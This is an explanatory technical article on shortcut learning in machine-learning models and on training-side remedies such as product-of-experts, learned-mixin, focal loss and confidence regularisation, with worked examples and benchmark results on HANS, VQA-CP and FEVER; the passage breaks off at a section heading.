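# Changing the learner to prevent shortcut learning: ensembles, adversarial training and mutual-information penalties, and their limits

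## Shortcuts, biased data and what it means to change the learner

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to base its predictions on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays well at the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly at new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and the hospital's pneumonia rate predicted the disease reasonably well. Researchers also call this behaviour spurious correlation, dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them.

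The obvious remedy is better data. Researchers have also tried keeping the same data and changing the learner: the training objective, the model's architecture, or the trained model. Some of these methods pair the model with a deliberately biased helper or an adversary, while others perturb its inputs or penalise the information it keeps.

### Word overlap as a running case

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The usual training set is MNLI, with 392,702 sentence pairs. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor". Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a model could get this pair right by checking only for shared words. The same check would wrongly predict that "The doctors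 visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors".

Word overlap is a shortcut here, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when the data change. Who did what to whom is a core feature, which keeps predicting the label because the task is about it. The banker pair is bias-aligned because the shortcut gives the right label, and the lawyer pair is bias-conflicting because the shortcut gives the wrong one. Dataset bias is the correlation in the data that lets the shortcut predict the label.

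*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines a dataset with label y as biased if it has another attribute b such that H(y|b) ≈ 0, meaning that b leaves almost no uncertainty about y, and if a model can find a rule that exploits b. Which attribute is the bias depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird by its looks, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the background is the core feature and the plumage is the shortcut.

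McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often the overlap rule holds in MNLI. Among the pairs whose hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can handle them with a second crude rule about negation. If the second rule breaks none of the supporting cases, the two rules together are right on about 95% of these pairs. One likely source of the bias is that crowd workers tend to make an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise, as Du, He and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*.

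### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so an example counts the same whether or not the shortcut works on it. Suppose a dataset has 100 sentence pairs, split evenly between two labels, and 95 of the pairs are bias-aligned while 5 are bias-conflicting. A model that looks only at word overlap labels 95 pairs correctly.

The loss that classifiers usually minimise is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. A model that knows nothing and gives each label 50% pays 1 bit per example. A model that puts 95% on the label suggested by the overlap pays

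0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

Using the cue cuts the loss by 71% before the model has learned anything about who visited whom. Five pairs account for three quarters of the remaining loss. A large network may memorise those pairs, a risk that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* attributes to models with far more parameters than the data require. If it does, the training loss falls to nearly zero while the model still relies on the shortcut.

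A model that learned the grammar would do better than one that relied on the shortcut, though, getting all 100 pairs right with a loss close to 0 bits. Which solution training finds depends largely on which cue is easier to learn, as Nam and colleagues showed with Colored MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in which colour and digit go together. With 99% of the training images bias-aligned, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. When the network was instead trained to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut, it scored 99.97% after biased training and 100% after unbiased training, even though the correlation in the biased set was just as strong.

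The strength of the correlation also matters. For the digit task, ordinary training gave 77.6% when 95% of the images were bias-aligned and 35.3% when 99.5% were. These are toy images with a single, obvious cue, and ease of learning doesn't fully explain which cues a model uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models sometimes pick up a spurious cue that is not inherently easier to learn than the relevant one.

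### The robustness gap and the tests that measure it

An ordinary test set is a random sample from the same source as the training data, so it has the same bias. Geirhos and colleagues show why this matters with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, size or position, and a test with the same arrangement could not show which one it used. When the researchers moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had relied on position.

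The robustness gap is the difference in score between ordinary test data and test data on which the shortcut fails. Its size depends on how thoroughly the second set breaks the correlation between the shortcut and the label. The overlap-only model from the count above scores 95% on ordinary data. It scores 50% where overlap is uncorrelated with the label, a gap of 45 points, and 5% where the correlation is reversed, a gap of 90 points.

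The standard test of this kind for inference is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. It has 30,000 pairs, all with full word overlap, and entailment is the right answer for exactly half. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art, on MNLI and tested it on HANS. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer, depending on the kind of overlap, and between 4% and 16% on the pairs where overlap misleads. A HANS score is hard to interpret without knowing which half it covers, because BERT's drop from its MNLI score is 72 points on the misleading half but only 29 points over all of HANS, where random guessing would score 50%.

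Difficulty alone does not explain the result. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did equally well on both halves, and three linguists reached 97%. The figures for BERT are now dated, and they don't hold for every similar model. Du and colleagues cite a finding that RoBERTa, a closely related model that was pretrained differently, beats BERT on HANS by around 20% at the same size.

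Visual question answering models, which answer questions about images, can also learn shortcuts, because many questions have a common answer whatever the image shows. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) re-split an existing dataset so that the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. In one version of the resulting benchmark, VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The Stacked Attention Network, a widely used model at the time, scored 52.0% on the original split and 25.0% on the new one. A model given only the question scored 43.0% on the original split, which suggests that much of the 52.0% didn't depend on the image.

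In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model has to find the stretch of a passage that answers a question. Du and colleagues describe two shortcuts for such tasks: words that the question shares with the passage, and the answer's usual position, for example always in the same sentence. If a model relies on position, testing it on passages with the answer elsewhere will reveal this.

Medical images are the most recent case, and the one where failure would do the most harm. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the patient's sex correctly predicted the diagnosis in 95% of them. They measured AUROC, the percentage chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; guessing gives 50.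 Ordinary training reached 79 on both the original test set and a balanced set, where sex and diagnosis were unrelated. The score fell, to 46, only when they reversed the correlation, so testing on the balanced set alone would have shown a robustness gap of zero.

### Changing the data or changing the learner

Data-centric methods collect new examples, rebalance the old ones or augment them with altered copies. These methods can work very well when people can name the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built on the HANS templates to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS.

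The gain carried over unevenly to cases the new examples did not cover. On a separate set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), again with full word overlap, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. When the researchers added non-entailed passive sentences but no entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the additions, that passives mean "no entailment". Du and colleagues object more generally that refining a dataset removes only the biases somebody has recognised. It also takes labour, since someone has to label the bias or write the counterexamples.

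A model-centric method changes the objective, the architecture or the trained model and leaves the data as collected. The HANS results show that the learner matters even before any repair. McCoy and colleagues trained older networks on the same MNLI data and tested them on misleading pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken piece of the premise. A network that reads a sentence along its parse tree got 6% of these pairs right, and one that reads word by word got 2%. Both scores are very low, but the difference came from the architecture alone. In a clearer case that Geirhos and colleagues mention, a convolutional network cannot take the position shortcut with the stars and moons because it is designed to apply the same filters everywhere in an image.

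If every training example is bias-aligned, the data contain nothing that separates the shortcut from the core feature, so no objective computed from those data alone can tell them apart. Training then requires outside information, either the name of the shortcut or an assumption about how shortcuts behave. Using a convolutional network, for example, adds the assumption that position does not matter.

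Reweighting falls between the two families. It multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, and training minimises Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ instead of the plain average. If each of the 5 conflicting pairs in the count above gets a weight of 19, together they weigh as much as the 95 aligned ones, and the overlap-only model scores 50%. Putting 19 copies of each conflicting pair in the training set would have the same effect on the loss. Reweighting belongs on the model side by the definition above because it leaves the collected data unchanged, but it has the same effect as rebalancing.

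Surveys therefore classify it differently. Du and colleagues put it under data, as do Müller and Berens, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* puts it under the model. Müller and Berens list invariant risk minimisation, which looks for predictors that hold up across environments such as different hospitals, under both. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of image encoders, instead divides the field by timing, into changes to the data, changes during training and changes after training.

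In practice, rebalancing the data can be combined with changing the learner. Across their three datasets, Müller and Berens got the most consistent results from rebalancing together with a penalty on the representation. In the chest X-ray experiment, rebalancing alone raised the score on the reversed test from 46 to 84, so a method that changes the model has to beat 84 to justify the extra effort.

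### What a method must know and where it acts

One reasonable way to sort model-centric methods is by whether somebody must name the bias in advance. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026), a paper on spurious correlations, similarly distinguishes methods that receive information about the bias from methods that infer it from how a model learns.

The methods also differ in where they act. A classifier turns its input into a representation, the internal vector from which its last layer makes the prediction. A product of experts acts on the predictions. During training, it multiplies the class probabilities of the main model, the one meant for use, by those of a bias-only model that predicts from the shortcut alone. An adversary acts on the representation. It is a second classifier trained to predict the bias from the representation, while gradient reversal flips the sign of the training signal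 so that the network learns to make this classifier fail. Penalties on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another, also act on the representation. Virtual adversarial training perturbs the input and penalises the largest change in the prediction that a small perturbation can cause.

| Where the method acts | Bias named in advance | Bias not named |
|---|---|---|
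| Predictions | Product of experts with a bias-only model built for the named cue | Ensemble with a weak learner, a helper limited in size, data or training time |
| Inputs | Penalty on the influence of input parts that people have marked as misleading | Adversarial and virtual adversarial perturbation |
| Representation | Adversary with gradient reversal; penalty on mutual information with the labelled bias | Compression of everything the representation carries |

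The methods in the right-hand column avoid the work of labelling, but they assume that what a weak learner picks up is the shortcut. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* points out that the weak learner's mistakes may instead mark examples that are mislabelled or hard for ordinary reasons. The methods in the left-hand column target a named bias, which may not be the one the model actually uses. The same paper warns that suppressing one shortcut can amplify another.

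## Product-of-experts training against a known bias

A product of experts multiplies the class probabilities of several models and rescales the results to sum to 1. The method goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 2002. In 2019, three groups proposed it at about the same time as a way to keep a model from relying on a known shortcut. If a helper model already supplies the shortcut's predictions during training, the main model has little reason to learn the shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019), one of the three proposals, tested the method on tasks ranging from inference to questions about images.

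### Two models in training, one at test time

Clark and colleagues first trained the bias-only model. For the word-overlap bias, they used a small linear classifier that can't determine who visited whom. Its five features are whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, what percentage of them do, and two measures of how similar in meaning the two sentences' words are.

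They then freeze the bias-only model, so that its parameters stay fixed, and train the main model on the same data. For each example, the main model gives class c a probability p(c) and the bias-only model gives it b(c). The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct label gets in the renormalised product,

p̂(c) = p(c) · b(c) / Σₖ p(k) · b(k).

Suppose the classes are entailment, neutral and contradiction. The bias-only model outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) because the two sentences share many words, and the main model outputs (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The products are 0.16, 0.02 and 0.06, which rescale to 0.67, 0.08 and 0.25. The combined prediction is entailment, although the main model alone predicts contradiction. Researchers discard the bias-only model after training and use only the main model's output at test time.

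Knowledge about the bias is used only to build the bias-only model, which can be any kind of predictor. For visual question answering, Clark and colleagues gave the model only the question type, one of 65 labels such as "What color is". For reading comprehension, their bias-only model scored each sentence of the passage by the distinctive words it shared with the question.

### Deriving the product from Bayes' rule

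Clark and colleagues justify the product with a short derivation. Split the input x into the shortcut, s, and everything else, r. Assume that s and r are independent given the label c: once the label is known, the shortcut carries no further information about the rest of the input. Then

p(c | s, r) ∝ p(c | r) · p(s | c, r)  (Bayes' rule)

= p(c | r) · p(s | c)  (independence given the label)

∝ p(c | r) · p(c | s) / p(c)  (Bayes' rule again).

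The goal is a main model that computes p(c | r), the probability of the label without the shortcut. Training it directly is usually impossible because the shortcut can't be removed from the input. For example, deleting the shared words from a sentence pair would also delete most of its meaning. But the bias-only model estimates p(c | s), and the training data reflect how labels depend on the whole input. If the product of the two models has to match those labels and the bias-only model already supplies p(c | s), the main model has to supply the remaining factor, p(c | r).

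Suppose entailment and non-entailment are equally common, and a model is given the pair "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". If overlap alone favours entailment by 19 to 1 and the grammar alone favours non-entailment by 99 to 1, together they give odds of 19 to 99, or a 16% chance of entailment. For the product to reach 16%, the main model must give entailment a 1% chance, which is what the grammar alone supports.

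Dividing by p(c), the overall frequency of the class, avoids counting it twice, since p(c | r) and p(c | s) each include it. If 90% of examples belong to one class and neither part of the input is informative, the plain product gives that class 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 99%, and dividing by the prior brings this back to 90%. Clark and colleagues leave the term out. In MNLI the classes are equally common, so omitting it makes no difference. In reading comprehension the bias-only model can't easily learn a class prior, and in visual question answering they wanted to remove the prior anyway.

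### What the gradient does

Let z(c) be the main model's logit for class c, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to z(c) is p̂(c) − 1 for the correct class and p̂(c) for every other class. In ordinary training, the derivative has the same form, with the main model's own p(c) in place of p̂(c).

At the start of training, the main model's predictions are roughly uniform, so if the bias model outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the normalized product is also about (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The gradient on the correct logit then has size 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the first class is correct (a bias-aligned example) and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if the second class is correct (a bias-conflicting example). The bias-conflicting example's gradient is therefore 4.5 times as large, whereas ordinary training would give both examples a gradient of size 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

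Average gradients show why the main model stops learning the cue. Suppose the shortcut is right on 80% of examples and the rest of the input is uninformative. In ordinary training, the average gradient on the class the shortcut points to (the cued class) is 0.33 − 0.80 = −0.47, which raises that class's logit. With the product, it is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. The gradients from aligned and conflicting examples cancel, so training does not push the main model to favour the cued class.

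That cancellation requires the bias-only model to be calibrated, meaning that the labels to which it gives 80% are right 80% of the time. If it gives 95% to the class suggested by a cue that is right 80% of the time, the average gradient is +0.15 and the main model learns to avoid that class. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best possible main model under this loss gives each class c a probability proportional to P(c | x)/b(c), so every error in b passes into it. If the whole input favours entailment by 9 to 1 and the overlap, properly measured, accounts for 4 to 1, the main model should favour entailment by 2.25 to 1. If an overconfident bias-only model gives odds of 19 to 1 instead, the main model's odds become 9 to 19 and it predicts the wrong label.

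Xiong and colleagues found that the usual bias-only models were poorly calibrated, so they rescaled the models' outputs after training and before building the product. With the better of their two methods, BERT's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS, the test where word overlap misleads on half the pairs, and from 82.8% to 84.1% on ordinary MNLI data. Ordinary training gave 61.2% on HANS and 84.2% on MNLI, so calibration removed nearly all of the accuracy loss on ordinary data. The same fix gave inconsistent results in image classification, possibly because labels like "bird" are less ambiguous than labels like "neutral".

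### When the shortcut is not independent of the rest

The independence assumption is often too strong. Some inputs contain signs that the shortcut will be unreliable, which are available to the main model but not to the bias-only model. Clark and colleagues built a version of MNLI, called Dependent, to test this. In 80% of examples, they prefixed the hypothesis with a token that matched the label 90% of the time and put a "0" at the end. In the other 20%, the front token was random and the end token was "1". The bias-only model received only the front token.

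Overall, the front token is right in about 79% of examples (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.33), so the bias-only model should always give the cued class a probability of about 79%. This is far too high when the end token is "1", because the front token is then right only a third of the time. The loss depends only on the product, so the main model can reduce it by giving the cued class a low probability in these examples. If it had no other information about the class, its best choice would be about 6%, which offsets the bias-only model's 79% and brings the product back to one third. At test time the bias-only model is removed, but the main model still makes this correction.

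The main model did replace the shortcut with a smaller bias in the opposite direction. On examples ending in "1", it gave the cued class 22.5% on average, where an unbiased model would have given 33%. Its accuracy on test data with random front tokens was 71.9%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training and 78.9% for the same network trained on unbiased data.

The product came closer on the simpler Indicator version, with 76.3% against 78.9%. In that version, the front token matched the label 80% of the time and there was no end token.

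### A gate on the bias-only model

The repair that Clark and colleagues propose is called learned-mixin. It lets the main model decide, for each input, how much the bias-only model should count:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b), with g(x) = softplus(w · h).

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, h is the main model's last hidden layer, and w is a vector learned with the other parameters. The function softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) keeps the gate g from going negative, because a negative gate would reverse the bias. The formula is the plain product when g = 1, and the bias-only model has no effect when g = 0. For a bias output of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a gate of 2 raises the 0.8 to 0.97 and a gate of 0.5 lowers it to 0.59.

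On Dependent, the learned gate value was 0.00 where the front token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere. The main model could now switch off the helper instead of compensating for it. It gave the cued class an average probability of 34.5%, close to the correct third, and accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.8%.

The main model can also use the gate to switch off the bias model. It receives the whole input, including the shortcut, so it can learn the shortcut itself and set g to 0 everywhere. The product then equals the main model's output, and the method reduces to ordinary training. The loss doesn't prevent this, because it measures only how well the combination fits the biased labels. Clark and colleagues saw this happen in reading comprehension, where the average gate value fell to 0.13.

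To discourage the model from closing the gate, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, w′ · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)), where H is the entropy of the gated bias output and w′ sets the penalty's strength. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, which is what a gate of 0 produces. For the (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) output, it is 1.58 bits at g = 0, 0.92 at g = 1 and 0.23 at g = 2. Closing the gate therefore increases the penalty on every example, and in the reading-comprehension experiment the average gate rose from 0.13 to 5.16. The best strength varied from 0.005 to 2.0 between datasets, and Clark and colleagues chose it on the test sets, which makes the results with the penalty look better than they should.

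### Results on biased benchmarks

The table gives the scores that Clark and colleagues report on test data where the shortcut fails. Their reweighting baseline weights each example by 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label y.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
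| VQA-CP v2 | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| HANS (BERT) | 62.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| TriviaQA-CP (locations) | 41.2 | 40.1 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 |

On VQA-CP, where the usual answers to each type of question change between training and test, the plain product gained less than a point, while the gated version gained more than nine. Some questions' opening words give away the answer much more than others', and the gate's value varied accordingly. It was 5.61 for a training question "How many animals?" with the typical answer 2, and 0.17 for "How many birds?" with the answer 17.

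On HANS, by contrast, the gate alone added little, and plain reweighting beat every form of the product. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs and suspect that the more complicated losses increased them.

Adversarial SQuAD adds a distractor sentence to each passage, written to resemble the question without answering it. The best method gained 9.3 points on this test but fell from 80.6 to 75.9 on ordinary SQuAD. Part of the gain came from knowing how the test was built. The distractors never contain numbers or pronouns from the question, so Clark and colleagues left such words out of the bias-only model's scores. When those words were included, the same method scored 48.3 on Adversarial SQuAD.

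They built TriviaQA-CP by removing all questions about locations from the training data and testing on those questions. A model trained on this data can learn never to answer with a place. Their bias-only model was given only the type of each named entity in the passage, such as person or place. Product-of-experts training gained 3.2 points on the location questions with no loss on ordinary ones.

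Reweighting failed on three of the four tests, and another synthetic dataset, Excluder, suggests one reason. Its front token matches the label only 3% of the time, so the token rules out one class and leaves the other two about equally likely. The bias-only model therefore gives the correct label a probability of roughly 50% on almost every example, which makes the weights nearly equal. Reweighting then barely improves on ordinary training, with 70.4% accuracy compared with 68.1%. The product of experts uses the bias-only model's whole output, including the class it rules out, and reached 77.3%.

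### Other ways to write the loss

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the product from a different direction. They add the logits of the two models and train the main model to supply whatever the frozen one lacks, its residual. Adding logits before the softmax multiplies the probabilities, so the combination is the same. Their analysis makes the effect easier to see, though. Up to a constant, the loss on an example is

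−log p(y) + log Σₖ b(k) · p(k).

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss, and the right-hand term is a penalty that grows with the overlap between the two outputs. With b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the sum is 0.33 for a uniform main model, 0.66 for a main model that copies b, and 0.17 for one that puts 0.8 on another class.

He and colleagues tested how much bias residual fitting can handle. They put a label word in front of each hypothesis in SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions. In training, the word was the true label with a set probability and a random label otherwise. In the test, it was always random. The bias-only model saw the whole hypothesis, to simulate knowing roughly where the bias was but not what it was. When the set probability was 0.9, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy, while residual fitting lost at most about 5 points at any probability below 1.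 At 1, both methods did no better than guessing. Residual fitting fails there because the bias-only model predicts every training label perfectly, so the gradient on the main model is zero.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the bias-only and main models together instead of training and freezing the bias-only model first. The bias-only model is a small branch on top of the main one, and its own loss does not update any layers they share, because that would teach those layers the bias. On FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, a model can often predict the verdict from the claim's wording alone. On a symmetric version of the test set, where this no longer works, their product of experts scored 66.3%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. It did no worse than ordinary training on ordinary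 data.

They also propose the debiased focal loss, which drops the product and changes only the weights:

−(1 − b(y))^γ · log p(y).

With γ = 1, this is the reweighting in the table above. Their default is γ = 2, which gives an example a weight of 0.04 if the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.8, and a weight of 0.81 if it assigns 0.1. Accuracy on HANS was 69.3% with this method, 66.3% with their product of experts and 61.9% with ordinary training.

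Results with the focal loss also show that a smaller robustness gap can be misleading. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used this loss to train InferSent, an older and weaker sentence encoder, on SNLI so that it would rely less on cues in the hypothesis. The gap between its scores on the ordinary test and on a "hard" subset, where the hypothesis alone suggests the wrong label, shrank from 15.3 points to 0.5. Most of the change came from a 10.7-point fall in the ordinary score, while the hard score rose by only 4.1 points.

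In the example where the shortcut is right 80% of the time, a weight of 1 − b(y) leaves about a tenth of ordinary training's pull towards the cued class. A weight of 1/b(y) removes the pull entirely, because the conflicting examples then weigh 10 and the aligned ones 1.25. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, weighting by 1/b(y) scored 68.4% on HANS, about the same as their uncalibrated product of experts.

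### How large the gain on HANS is

Besides the groups already named, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, trained BERT on MNLI with a product against word overlap. The four results are similar:

| Work | Ordinary training | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 62.4 | 67.9 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 61.2 | 68.1 |
| Utama and colleagues | 61.1 | 69.2 |

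The gain of 4 to 8 points is real but noisy. In the five runs by Xiong and colleagues, the standard deviation was over 3 points both with and without the product of experts. The gain is also small compared with the 50% that guessing would score, or the 100% that BERT reached when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to its training data.

The average gain combines improvements of different sizes. He et al. report F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, separately for the misleading half of HANS. When BERT was trained against a bias-only model built from overlap features, its F1 rose from 7.8 to 70.9 on pairs that merely share their words, such as the one about the doctors and the lawyer. On pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken piece of the premise ("The senator near the lawyer danced", "The lawyer danced"), it rose from 0.4 to 41.2, still below the 50 that guessing would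 give.

Product-of-experts training protects only against the biases that the bias-only model captures. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used it to train BERT against cues in the hypothesis instead of word overlap, BERT scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly worse than after ordinary training.

### Recent uses

These losses are now standard baselines. *DBR* (2025), a paper on a newer penalty for language-understanding models, still compares against reweighting, product of experts, learned-mixin and confidence regularisation. Its formula for the product of experts adds the two models' probabilities, whereas Clark and colleagues add the logarithms of the probabilities. This may be a notational slip, but taken literally, the formula defines a different loss.

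*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses the term "product of experts" even more loosely, for a method that multiplies no probabilities. The method weights each training example by roughly 1/(confidence)^1.5, where confidence is the highest probability that a bias-only model, here one given only the hypothesis, assigns to any class, right or wrong. Examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong therefore count as little as those it gets confidently right, although the confidently wrong ones are what teach a model to ignore the cue. When ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, was trained this way on all of SNLI, accuracy went from 89.30% to 89.10%, and the share of its predictions that agree with the bias-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

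The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect classifier would agree with the bias-only model as often as the bias-only model is right, but Mathew gives the bias-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. If the lower figure is correct, the model with ordinary training agreed with the bias-only model only 4 points more often than a perfect classifier would. Mathew reports no tests on HANS or the hard subset of SNLI. On 150 ordinary test pairs with negation and high word overlap, accuracy was 82.7% against 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs. This single-author preprint is weak evidence that the method still helps newer models.

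### What the main model fails to learn

Every loss in this section shrinks the gradient on examples that the bias-only model solves, even though most of them are good training examples. For instance, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" does entail "The banker saw the actor", and the main model could learn some grammar from it. In product-of-experts training it learns little from this example, because the bias-only model already gives the right answer. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively reduces the amount of training data. They would prefer a method that makes the main model solve such examples by other means, and they suspect this would require control over how the model handles individual examples.

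Accuracy on ordinary data falls most when the bias-only model is good and the main model is weak. He and colleagues used a bias-only model with overlap features that gets 65% of MNLI right on its own. Training with it lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data from 84.5% to 81.7%. An older model that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8%, presumably because little was left in the data for it to learn. Deleting the examples that the bias-only model gets right instead lowered BERT's accuracy to 51.7%.

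Utama and colleagues traced their own drops in accuracy on MNLI to the same examples. When they added the bias-only model back at test time, accuracy on ordinary data returned to BERT's original level, but accuracy on HANS also fell back to BERT's poor level.

Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example and lowers only the certainty that the main model should express. They first train a teacher, an identical copy of the main model, in the ordinary way. If the teacher's output for an example is t, and β = b(y) is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label, the main model's target for class j is

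t(j)^(1−β) / Σₖ t(k)^(1−β).

If the teacher outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the target becomes (0.47, 0.26, 0.26) with β = 0.8 but stays almost unchanged at (0.87, 0.06, 0.06) with β = 0.1. The main model still learns that the banker pair is an entailment, but it does not learn to treat overlap as a reason for high confidence.

Confidence regularisation scored 69.1% on HANS, about the same as the product of experts (69.2%), while accuracy on ordinary MNLI data stayed at 84.3%. Part of the benefit comes from learning from a teacher, since the same procedure without softening the teacher's predictions raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%. On the symmetric FEVER test, confidence regularisation raised accuracy from 57.9% to 60.5%, less than the product of experts did (61.7%). But it slightly improved the score on ordinary FEVER data, which the product of experts lowered by 2.5 points.

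The approach works less well when the bias alone is enough to solve most of the training examples. Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions from Quora and tested it on PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. Overlap features alone are enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora training pairs correctly. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of the pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI.

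| Training | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Product-of-experts training gained 40 points on non-duplicates but lost 26 points on duplicates. Confidence regularisation produced only small gains and losses, because most of its targets were close to uniform and the main model had few clear examples to learn from. Adding a small number of unbiased examples helped more. With 2,500 PAWS pairs in the training data, confidence regularisation reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training on the same mixture.

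## Ensembles that have to find the bias themselves

Every product of experts described so far needs someone to know the shortcut and build a bias-only model for it. With a new dataset, nobody may know what the shortcut is. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "be different" supervision for the general idea of training a model to differ from a deliberately biased one. The biased model can be a weak learner instead of a hand-made model, one so limited that it presumably learns little beyond the shortcut.

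### A small network as the helper

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the helper's size. The helper was TinyBERT, with 4 million parameters, and the main model was BERT-base, with 110 million. They trained the helper on all of MNLI in the ordinary way, froze it, and then trained BERT with the two models' predicted probabilities multiplied together. The helper received the full sentence pairs and got 67% of MNLI right, compared with 84% for BERT.

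To find out what the helper had learned, they examined the 1,000 training examples it got wrong with the most confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for a pair with at least five words in common. Both patterns match shortcuts that researchers already knew about. On HANS, the helper scored 99.8% on the half where word overlap gives the right answer and 0.4% on the half where it gives the wrong one.

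Training BERT against this helper raised its accuracy on the misleading half from 26.7% to 56.4% and lowered it on the other half from 98.1% to 81.1%. Average accuracy over both halves rose by about 6 points, similar to the gain from a hand-built overlap model. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding some of the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, raised MNLI accuracy to 83.3%, but accuracy on the misleading half then reached only 41.4%.

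Elsewhere the results were weaker. On the hard subset of MNLI, where the label can't be predicted from the hypothesis alone, the product barely changed accuracy (77.0% before, 76.5% after). On the symmetric FEVER test, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0%, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had reached 66.3% with a helper built for that bias. F1 rose 0.9 points on Adversarial SQuAD but fell 5.6 points on ordinary SQuAD. Adding the ordinary loss improved both SQuAD scores, and Sanh and colleagues suspect that the helper had learned useful information there that the main model also needed.

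### A helper trained on 2,000 examples

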